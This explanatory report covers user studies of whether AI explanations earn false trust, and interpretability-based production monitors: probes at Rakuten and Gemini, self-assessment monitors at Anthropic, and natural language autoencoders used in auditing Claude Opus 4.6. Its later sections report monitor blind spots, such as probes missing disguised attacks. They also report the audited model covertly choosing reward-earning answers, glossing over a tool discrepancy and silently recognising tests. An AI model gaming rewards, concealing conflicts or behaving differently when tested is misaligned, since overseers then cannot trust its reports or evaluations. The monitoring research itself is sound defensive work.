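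A company can gain trust with a bad explanation, so a high trust score doesn't show that its explanations are accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment in which people saw language-model answers one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

### Predicting a simple model and catching its mistakes

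Even a very small model can be too complicated for people to use well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four online experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its multipliers, such as \$350,000 per bathroom, or only its prediction. All four versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

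The first experiment had 1,250 participants and tested three things:

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the multipliers of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight multipliers were worst, and did worse than those who saw none.
- **Following the model.** People followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, although they reported slightly more confidence in it. They would have done better, on average, to accept the predictions unchanged.
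- **Catching a mistake.** The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the multipliers corrected its prediction less than people who couldn't, although the multipliers showed exactly why the price was too high.

A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole US, gave much the same results. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the multipliers were no longer worse at correcting it. In the fourth, they were worse again, but the difference largely disappeared when people were told that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

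A bank could apply this fairly cheaply by asking loan officers for their own assessment before showing them the model's prediction, and by warning them when an application looks unlike the model's training data. The researchers also suggest showing a model's workings only when the user asks for them.

These participants were members of the public, and the larger model had only eight inputs. The experiments don't show how people would cope with an explanation of a neural network with billions of parameters. But if eight multipliers made a model harder to predict, a chart of fifty attribution scores is unlikely to help most customers.

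### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Specialists also misread explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. Some used a generalised additive model, which people can read directly, and others used SHAP to explain boosted decision trees. The researchers trained both models on 1994 US census data in which they had planted several problems.

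In one study, researchers tested whether 11 participants using SHAP or another explainability tool would notice problems. They changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as software sometimes does to fill in missing values. The tools' charts then showed a sharp rise in predicted income at 38. Only four participants noticed anything wrong. One of the others remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average the participants identified 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

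Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners. About half saw manipulated explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but no more likely to voice suspicions and about as willing to deploy it. Of all respondents, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy, and only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction measured.

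Some results were better. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and those with more experience read charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. One participant asked, as an engineer should, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

Many of the data scientists explained away the spike at age 38, which is easier to rationalize than a wolf classifier that relies on snow. This result is worrying because companies use these tools largely for debugging. A firm could test its own staff by planting a known fault in a model and seeing who finds it.

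### Reasons and sources in language-model answers

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, but these reasons do not necessarily describe how the model reached the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, and half of them were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

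The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two apply the formula above to an assistant that is right half the time, as Theta was, and to one that is right 95% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right, assistant 50% accurate | Final answers right, assistant 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
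| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People rated the justification for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 and for right answers 5.52, so the explanations gave them practically no help in telling the two apart. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

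When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed.

The last column is only a projection. People who know that an assistant is nearly always right may accept more of its answers and check fewer. Still, the projection shows why a persuasive explanation can improve decisions overall. When an assistant is right 95% of the time, people lose far more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones, and someone who accepted every answer would also be right 95% of the time. However, the remaining mistakes become harder to catch, which matters most when a single mistake has serious consequences.

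Sources helped even though participants clicked on them less than 30% of the time. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, while 45 said they had rejected answers that conflicted with the linked pages. The links in this experiment, even those accompanying wrong answers, led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. A product that cites pages which don't support its claims might increase trust without protecting users against errors.

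People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This result is more tentative because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them. It implies that a company could remove a useful warning sign by polishing its assistant's explanations without improving its answers.

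### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many newer assistants also show some of the model's written reasoning, or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged whether answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned \$0.25 for each correct judgement.

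| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improved their judgement. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy of 60.4% equalled that of the two-sided group. Of the answers that people judged correct, the share that were wrong was highest (47.3%) when they saw no explanation.

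The one-sided argument fits the paper's warning better, because it led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of four percentage points is about four judgements. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a larger trial.

The explanation that people most often found helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer also led them to accept the most wrong answers. This was the one-sided argument, which they found helpful in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. Whether such reasoning is faithful is a separate question. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings would have picked the one-sided argument.

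### Length and stated uncertainty

Longer explanations can make people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. It also found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was, people's confidence moved closer to the model's and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A company needs a usable measure of the model's confidence to make this change.

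Other ways of expressing doubt have had mixed results, and a warning on every answer can make people doubt them all. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance and highlighting helped people catch errors. In another experiment it describes, marking individual uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

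Letting people question the system may not prevent over-reliance either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that greater trust in the system and a better understanding of it partly explained why users of explanation interfaces over-relied on it.

### Whether people decide better

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare people who get AI advice with an explanation to people who get the same advice without one. If they compare the first group only with people working alone, they may credit the explanation with the benefit of the advice. In earlier meta-analyses, people with explained AI advice did better than people without AI, but the explanations added little or nothing to the benefit of the advice.

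Haag (2026) notes in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* that some experiments report better decisions with explanations, while others report negligible or even negative effects. Raees and Papangelis found a similar split among 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Seven reported that an intervention, such as an explanation, had a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may be a poor guide to how loan officers behave.

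Some of the positive results come from large or realistic experiments. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal and found that explanations improved their performance (*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*). In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of how the AI generally made predictions judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively.

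Results in medicine are also mixed. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in systems that worked well and reduced it in systems that made many errors. But they sometimes had the opposite effect, and clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations were wrong.

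The most useful additions in these experiments, such as a link, a counterargument or a warning that a case was unusual, gave people a way to check the advice. A fluent paragraph supporting the answer gives them much less they can use to check it. This pattern would explain many of the disagreements, but it is an interpretation of studies that used different tasks, and none of them tested it directly.

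### Evidence from customers

The claim that explanations win customers rests on the laboratory experiments above and on testimony from people who build or sell AI. The experiments measured ratings and judgements, not sales, complaints or renewals. The testimony is good evidence that clients ask for explanations before they buy, but not that customers use them afterwards.

Two studies involved people more like ordinary users. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* describes one in which people found decisions to remove online content more trustworthy and acceptable when humans and AI made them jointly and explained them than when humans alone made the same decisions. Atf and Lewis describe another, in which residents of a district in Vienna helped develop a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it had little effect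 on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool mostly because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit, an advantage a business can't gain by adding explanations such as SHAP charts.

A bank could test whether explanations earn customers' trust and improve their decisions by sending a randomly chosen half of its refused applicants a fuller explanation than the law requires. It would then compare the two groups' complaints, successful appeals, later applications and the number of customers who left. Complaints alone would be misleading, because a good explanation might increase them by helping people notice mistakes, such as the bank using the wrong income.

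### Explanations that people can contest

Another reason to explain a decision is to help the people it affects contest it, as Dhar and colleagues argue. Most of the experiments above instead tested whether a user should accept an AI system's advice. A refused loan applicant doesn't face that choice, because the bank has already acted on the advice. But an explanation can show the applicant that the bank has mixed up two people's records, even if it doesn't make the loan officer more accurate.

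Another argument for explanations is that they respect the customer's dignity. A bank that gives its reasons for refusing an applicant treats them as a person who may have an answer, rather than as a case to process. On this view, the bank owes the applicant an explanation even if the refusal was correct and the applicant can do nothing to change it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose experiments were discouraging, also accept that there can be ethical reasons for transparency. For example, policymakers may want assurance that a model used in court doesn't rely on race.

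Explanations must be faithful if they are to help customers contest decisions or treat them with respect. An applicant who receives a plausible but false reason will contest the wrong fact and probably lose, and giving someone a reason that played no part in the decision is hardly respectful. A company that explains only to increase trust has less incentive to check that its explanations are faithful, because customers may trust a false one just as much. Contesting a decision also requires someone at the company who will read the customer's reply and has the authority to change the outcome.

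## Reading a model's internal activity to monitor it in production

SHAP and LIME use only a model's inputs and outputs. A company with access to a large language model's activations can also check them, as the model processes text, for signs of something specific, such as a phone number or a request for help with hacking. A few companies now do this in live products. They use it mostly to catch unwanted content, so it is debatable whether their detectors count as explainability tools.

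### How a probe works

When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Call the list for one token at one layer $h$. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, $h$ contains 4,096 numbers. A probe takes $h$ and returns the probability $p$ that the text has some property:

$$p = \mathrm{clf}(h)$$

Here clf can be any small classifier. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

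$$\mathrm{clf}(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

To build one, an engineer does the following:

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the texts through the language model without changing its parameters, and save the activations from a layer near the middle.
3. Adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimize $-[\ell\log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)]$, summed over the examples, where $\ell$ is the label. This penalises the probe most when it is confident and wrong.
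4. Choose a threshold for $p$ above which the system raises a flag.

A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,097 parameters. A company that is running the model to answer customers already computes $h$, so the probe adds almost nothing to its computing costs.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations may reveal that a loan application is in French even if the language has no effect on the model's recommendation.

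### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The numbers in $h$ mean little to a person. The usual explanation is that a language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe the standard version, which first encodes $h$ as a longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

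$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one item in the dictionary, or learned feature, and each number in $z$ is the amount of that feature present. Training minimizes

$$\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing $h$. The second adds up the entries of $z$, which penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it uses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

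Suppose $h$ has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild $h$ perfectly from 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, with a penalty of $7\alpha$. It could also use 5 of the third feature alone, with a penalty of $5\alpha$. Training favours the option with the smaller penalty, which has one active feature instead of two. If the third feature is active mainly on street addresses, a person can read $z$ as "this is an address".

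The autoencoder isn't given a list of features to find, and the features it learns have no names. According to Tatsat and Shater, a second AI model usually names them by reading the texts on which each feature is most active and proposing a label such as "references to London". In practice, the reconstruction $h'$ never exactly matches the original activity $h$, so the dictionary leaves out some of the network's activity.

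An engineer can then train a probe on the learned features instead of the raw activations:

$$p = \mathrm{clf}(z)$$

The autoencoder calculates $z$ from $h$, so $z$ can't contain any information that $h$ lacks. With plenty of good labelled examples, a probe on $h$ should therefore be at least as accurate as a probe on $z$, which researchers call an SAE probe. An SAE probe can only be more accurate if the right pattern is easier to learn from $z$, which matters most when the labelled examples are few or unlike the data the probe will be used on.

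### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese online retail and services company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the messages customers type to its AI agent. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the purpose was to stop personal data from reaching outside model providers. Goodfire, an American company that sells tools for reading models' internal activity, built a detector for this data with Rakuten's staff.

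The two companies trained the detector entirely on artificial messages because using real customers' data would have defeated the purpose. The detector still had to work on real messages in English and Japanese, miss as little as possible, and be cheap enough to run on every message.

The technical account, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), describes a "sidecar", a small model that runs alongside the one that answers the customer. The sidecar was Llama 3.1 8B. For each message, the system

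- splits the text into pieces of up to 128 tokens and runs the sidecar on each piece;
- takes $h$ for every token from the end of layer 12;
- converts $h$ into $z$ with a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 learned features, of which it keeps only the most active;
- classifies each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

The researchers trained the autoencoder beforehand on ordinary English and Japanese web text. For the last step, they used a random forest, which did better on $z$ than the other classifiers they tried.

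They compared this SAE probe with probes on raw activations and with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. They tested the methods on artificial messages like those used in training, on a mixture closer to Rakuten's traffic, and on real messages. They cared most about recall, the share of personal data that a method finds. The SAE probe's recall held up considerably better than that of the raw-activation probes when they moved from artificial messages to real ones.

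They also tried simply prompting a language model to find the personal data. Llama 3.1 8B got an F1 score of 51% when prompted, while the SAE probe got 96% from the same model's activations. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If messages contained 1,000 pieces of personal data, a detector could score 96% while missing 40 of them and raising 40 false flags.

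Prompting larger models worked about as well as using the probe but cost much more. Goodfire says the probe costs about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini (a fifteenth, according to its customer story) and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. These figures include the cost of running the sidecar.

The gap between 51% and 96% shows that a small model can hold information that prompting fails to bring out. It is weaker evidence for using probes, because fine-tuning can bring out such information too. The fine-tuned DeBERTa matched the SAE probe's recall when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering at least half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that probes are the wrong choice in some contexts, but argues that a company already running a sidecar can add a detector for something else at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the existing ones,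 whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training or a second model.

Rakuten put the SAE probe into production. Goodfire, which co-wrote the study and benefits commercially from the claim, calls this the first known business use of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard for language models. The published scores come from tests run before deployment, so they don't show how much personal data the probe has missed since. The study is more credible for reporting that a smaller model outperformed its own probe.

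### Why sparse autoencoders won here and lost elsewhere

Goodfire was surprised that its SAE probe beat the plain probes. It notes that in most earlier comparisons, learned features did no better than raw activations and tended to do worse on unfamiliar data. Two of its staff discussed the same problem in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. The episode notes list personal data detection among the tasks on which sparse autoencoders sometimes do worse than raw activations.

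Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and predicted that probes on readable features would cope better with new kinds of data. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false". They blame part of their slow progress on judging the autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful.

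The team has since given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now picks practical problems related to AI safety and judges a method by whether it helps with a concrete task. It advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or an ordinary probe, and developing more elaborate ones only if those fail. A company following this advice would test a prompted model and a linear probe before paying anyone to train a sparse autoencoder.

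Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its result was different:

- **A bigger change in the data.** Artificial messages may differ more from real ones than the training and test data in earlier studies did. A probe on raw activations has more opportunity to learn quirks of the artificial text.
- **A smaller dictionary.** Goodfire's autoencoder had eight learned features for each number in $h$, whereas most earlier ones had 32. A large dictionary may split "phone number" into many narrow features, and a small training set may contain examples of only some of them.
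- **A different task.** The Rakuten probe labels individual tokens. Two of the earlier studies classified whole prompts, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.
- **Japanese.** Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support it, and the earlier work used only English. On artificial data, Goodfire's SAE probes beat plain ones in Japanese and in the two languages mixed, but not in English alone.

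The last comparison is the most informative because the advantage disappears under conditions closer to those of the earlier studies. However, the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a larger dictionary, which may also have affected the result. SAE probes also did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. Both findings fit the idea that a sparse autoencoder helps when the labelled data is poor. A company with thousands of accurately labelled real messages in English has little reason to expect the same benefit.

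Companies may also be able to get readable detectors without training anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open models based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such neurons might suit a company that needs a rough filter before it has labels.

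### Misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, its main language model, take the simpler approach of reading raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is undisclosed, and say that the findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in products.

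The researchers' main difficulty was the length of prompts. A prompt to Gemini can contain about a million tokens, but training a probe on such long texts was 22 times more expensive, so they wanted one that could learn from short prompts. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If ten tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and the 990 tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses the request.

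Taking the single highest score avoids this, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, the run containing the request scores +5, and one odd token in a harmless file has less influence.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary short requests | False alarms on harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks disguised in a story |
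|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 0.3% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

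The change in design almost eliminated the problem with long attacks. It helped little with attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story, and the selected probe still missed more than 40% of these. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Kramár and colleagues combine such error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for prompted Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another variant of the probe had an error of 2.50%, so "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is fairer than their claim that this variant outperforms all the language models. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models because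 it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed. Rakuten's saving was smaller because it had to run a separate eight-billion-parameter model to get activations.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who deal with them. If a service receives a million ordinary requests and 100 short attacks, the selected probe would flag about 7,000 of the former and 91 of the latter, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe's score decides what happens next:

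$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if the score is at most } \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if it is between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if it is at least } \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the probe passed 8% of requests to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

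### Monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic runs more than one kind of monitor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning as the model does more of its thinking without putting it into words.

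Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic researchers introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The text these tools produce is easier to read than a probe's score, but it can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

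*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's production monitors, which uses Claude's written assessment of a conversation rather than its activations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude generates an assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

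With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. The comparison measures agreement with another AI system, so it can't reveal mistakes that both made. Self-assessment has been in use since June 2026 and has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

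The one-sentence explanation has an advantage over a probe because it shows a human reviewer what to look for in a long conversation, and the reviewer can check it against the text. But the explanation is the model's own account of its judgement and may not be faithful.

### AI agents at Barclays

Tatsat and Shater, whose description of sparse autoencoders appears above, work in quantitative analytics at the British bank Barclays. In their 2025 paper, they applied such methods to financial tasks, including sentiment analysis and bias detection, using the open models GPT-2 and Gemma. They noted that firms had not yet widely adopted these methods and that the views in the paper were their own.

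Their later paper of the same short title, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), deals with AI agents. An agent completes a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and an early wrong call can spoil every later step. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the agent's activations into learned features, then uses linear probes to read signals about tool use from those features. They trained the probes on records of multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA dataset and applied the method to two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

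They also remove, or ablate, the features most closely associated with a tool decision and check whether the decision changes. This addresses the main weakness of probes, which can't show whether a feature helps to cause a decision or only accompanies it. If removing a feature stops the agent from calling the payment system, the feature helped to cause the call.

*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, calls the system a "research setup". Barclays is therefore a good example of a bank developing these tools, rather than relying on them.

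For agents that run on a closed model, whose activations a bank can't see, a sidecar model like Rakuten's would help only for some purposes. Any competent model that reads a message can help detect a phone number in it. A sidecar may be less useful for detecting that an agent is about to make a bad payment, because that depends partly on the agent's own computation, which the sidecar's activations may not reflect.

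### Whether a detector explains anything

Like a spam filter, a probe flags content but doesn't by itself explain a model's output. Rakuten's detector can show that certain words are probably an address, but it can't show why the assistant recommended one hotel over another. It also doesn't read the assistant's internal activity.

Nanda and colleagues say their practical approach is not mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a network's computations. This doesn't trouble them, because they judge the approach by whether it helps. The critical essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research judged this way will keep whatever beats the simpler methods on a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Rakuten's managers probably don't mind, since they wanted to protect personal data. The objection matters more for a company that buys an "interpretability"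 product expecting to be able to explain what its AI does.

An SAE probe has the potential to explain at least its own flags. If the classifier on top is linear, its score is

$$w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_nz_n + b$$

and most of the $z$'s are zero. An engineer could list the few active features with the largest contributions, and might find that "Japanese postcodes" triggered a false alarm on a product code. Rakuten's version uses a random forest, which doesn't split into such a simple sum, so the engineer would need something like SHAP to share out the credit among the learned features, with the problems that SHAP brings. Goodfire says that early investigation found the features its probe uses very interpretable, but it did not include those results in the study.

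Detectors are most useful for debugging, one of the three purposes for which companies buy explainability tools. A flag on a token shows an engineer where to look, and the probes can search far more traffic than people could read. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) extends the idea to agents that cheat on the tests used to train or evaluate them.

The benefit for legal compliance is narrower. Filtering out personal data may help a company meet its data-protection duties, but a probe's score would not tell a refused loan applicant how the bank used their data. Customers may trust a company more if fewer of their details leak, although most will probably never notice the detector. Some will notice it when it makes a mistake, such as a security professional whose harmless question is blocked. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, requests that the probe scores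 as most suspicious never reach the language model, so the company would have no written explanation to give that person.

A company that only needs a detector can compare a probe with a fine-tuned small model on its own data and choose whichever misses less at an acceptable cost. If it also wants to know why the detector raises alarms, it should ask the vendor to show which learned features caused a sample of false alarms, and that removing those features stops them.

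## How developers trace unwanted behaviour to its cause

An alarm from a probe doesn't show a developer why a model misbehaved. Finding the cause is part of debugging, the purpose for which practitioners most clearly use explanations, although the surveys said little about large language models. For those models, the work has five steps:

1. Notice the behaviour, in a test or through a complaint.
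2. Form a hypothesis about its cause.
3. Change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.
4. Fix the problem, for example by removing training examples and retraining.
5. Check that the behaviour has gone and that nothing else has broken.

Engineers can take all five steps by reading logs, changing prompts and running tests. Tools that read activations help mainly with the second step, because engineers may see from a log exactly what a model did and still have no idea why.

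### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder gives an engineer a list of learned features to interpret. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces a few short paragraphs instead. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, $V$, takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training both models minimizes the average rebuilding error:

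$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

A description that is good enough to rebuild the activation should contain much of the information in it. The researchers score this as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text still leaves out a good deal.

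This formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore added a first stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many texts and the two models are trained to convert between summaries and activations. They found little evidence that the models had developed a private code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected how well the activations were rebuilt.

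The prompt in the first stage asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and the researchers acknowledge that this "deliberately leads the witness". The tool's descriptions may sound like thoughts partly because it learned from imagined ones.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6, a language model of undisclosed size, before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian at a point in the prompt before the first plausible cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later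 found such examples. Retraining without those examples would have been a stronger test of the hypothesis.

In another case, researchers rigged a tool that runs code to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how learned features influence an output, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

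An engineer can also use the autoencoder for experiments, by editing a description and adding the resulting difference to the model's activation:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the operator's instructions) showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the setting is fragile, and the experiment doesn't appear to work through Anthropic's public API.

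The audit also suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of recognition in 16% of runs of a coding test that checks for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

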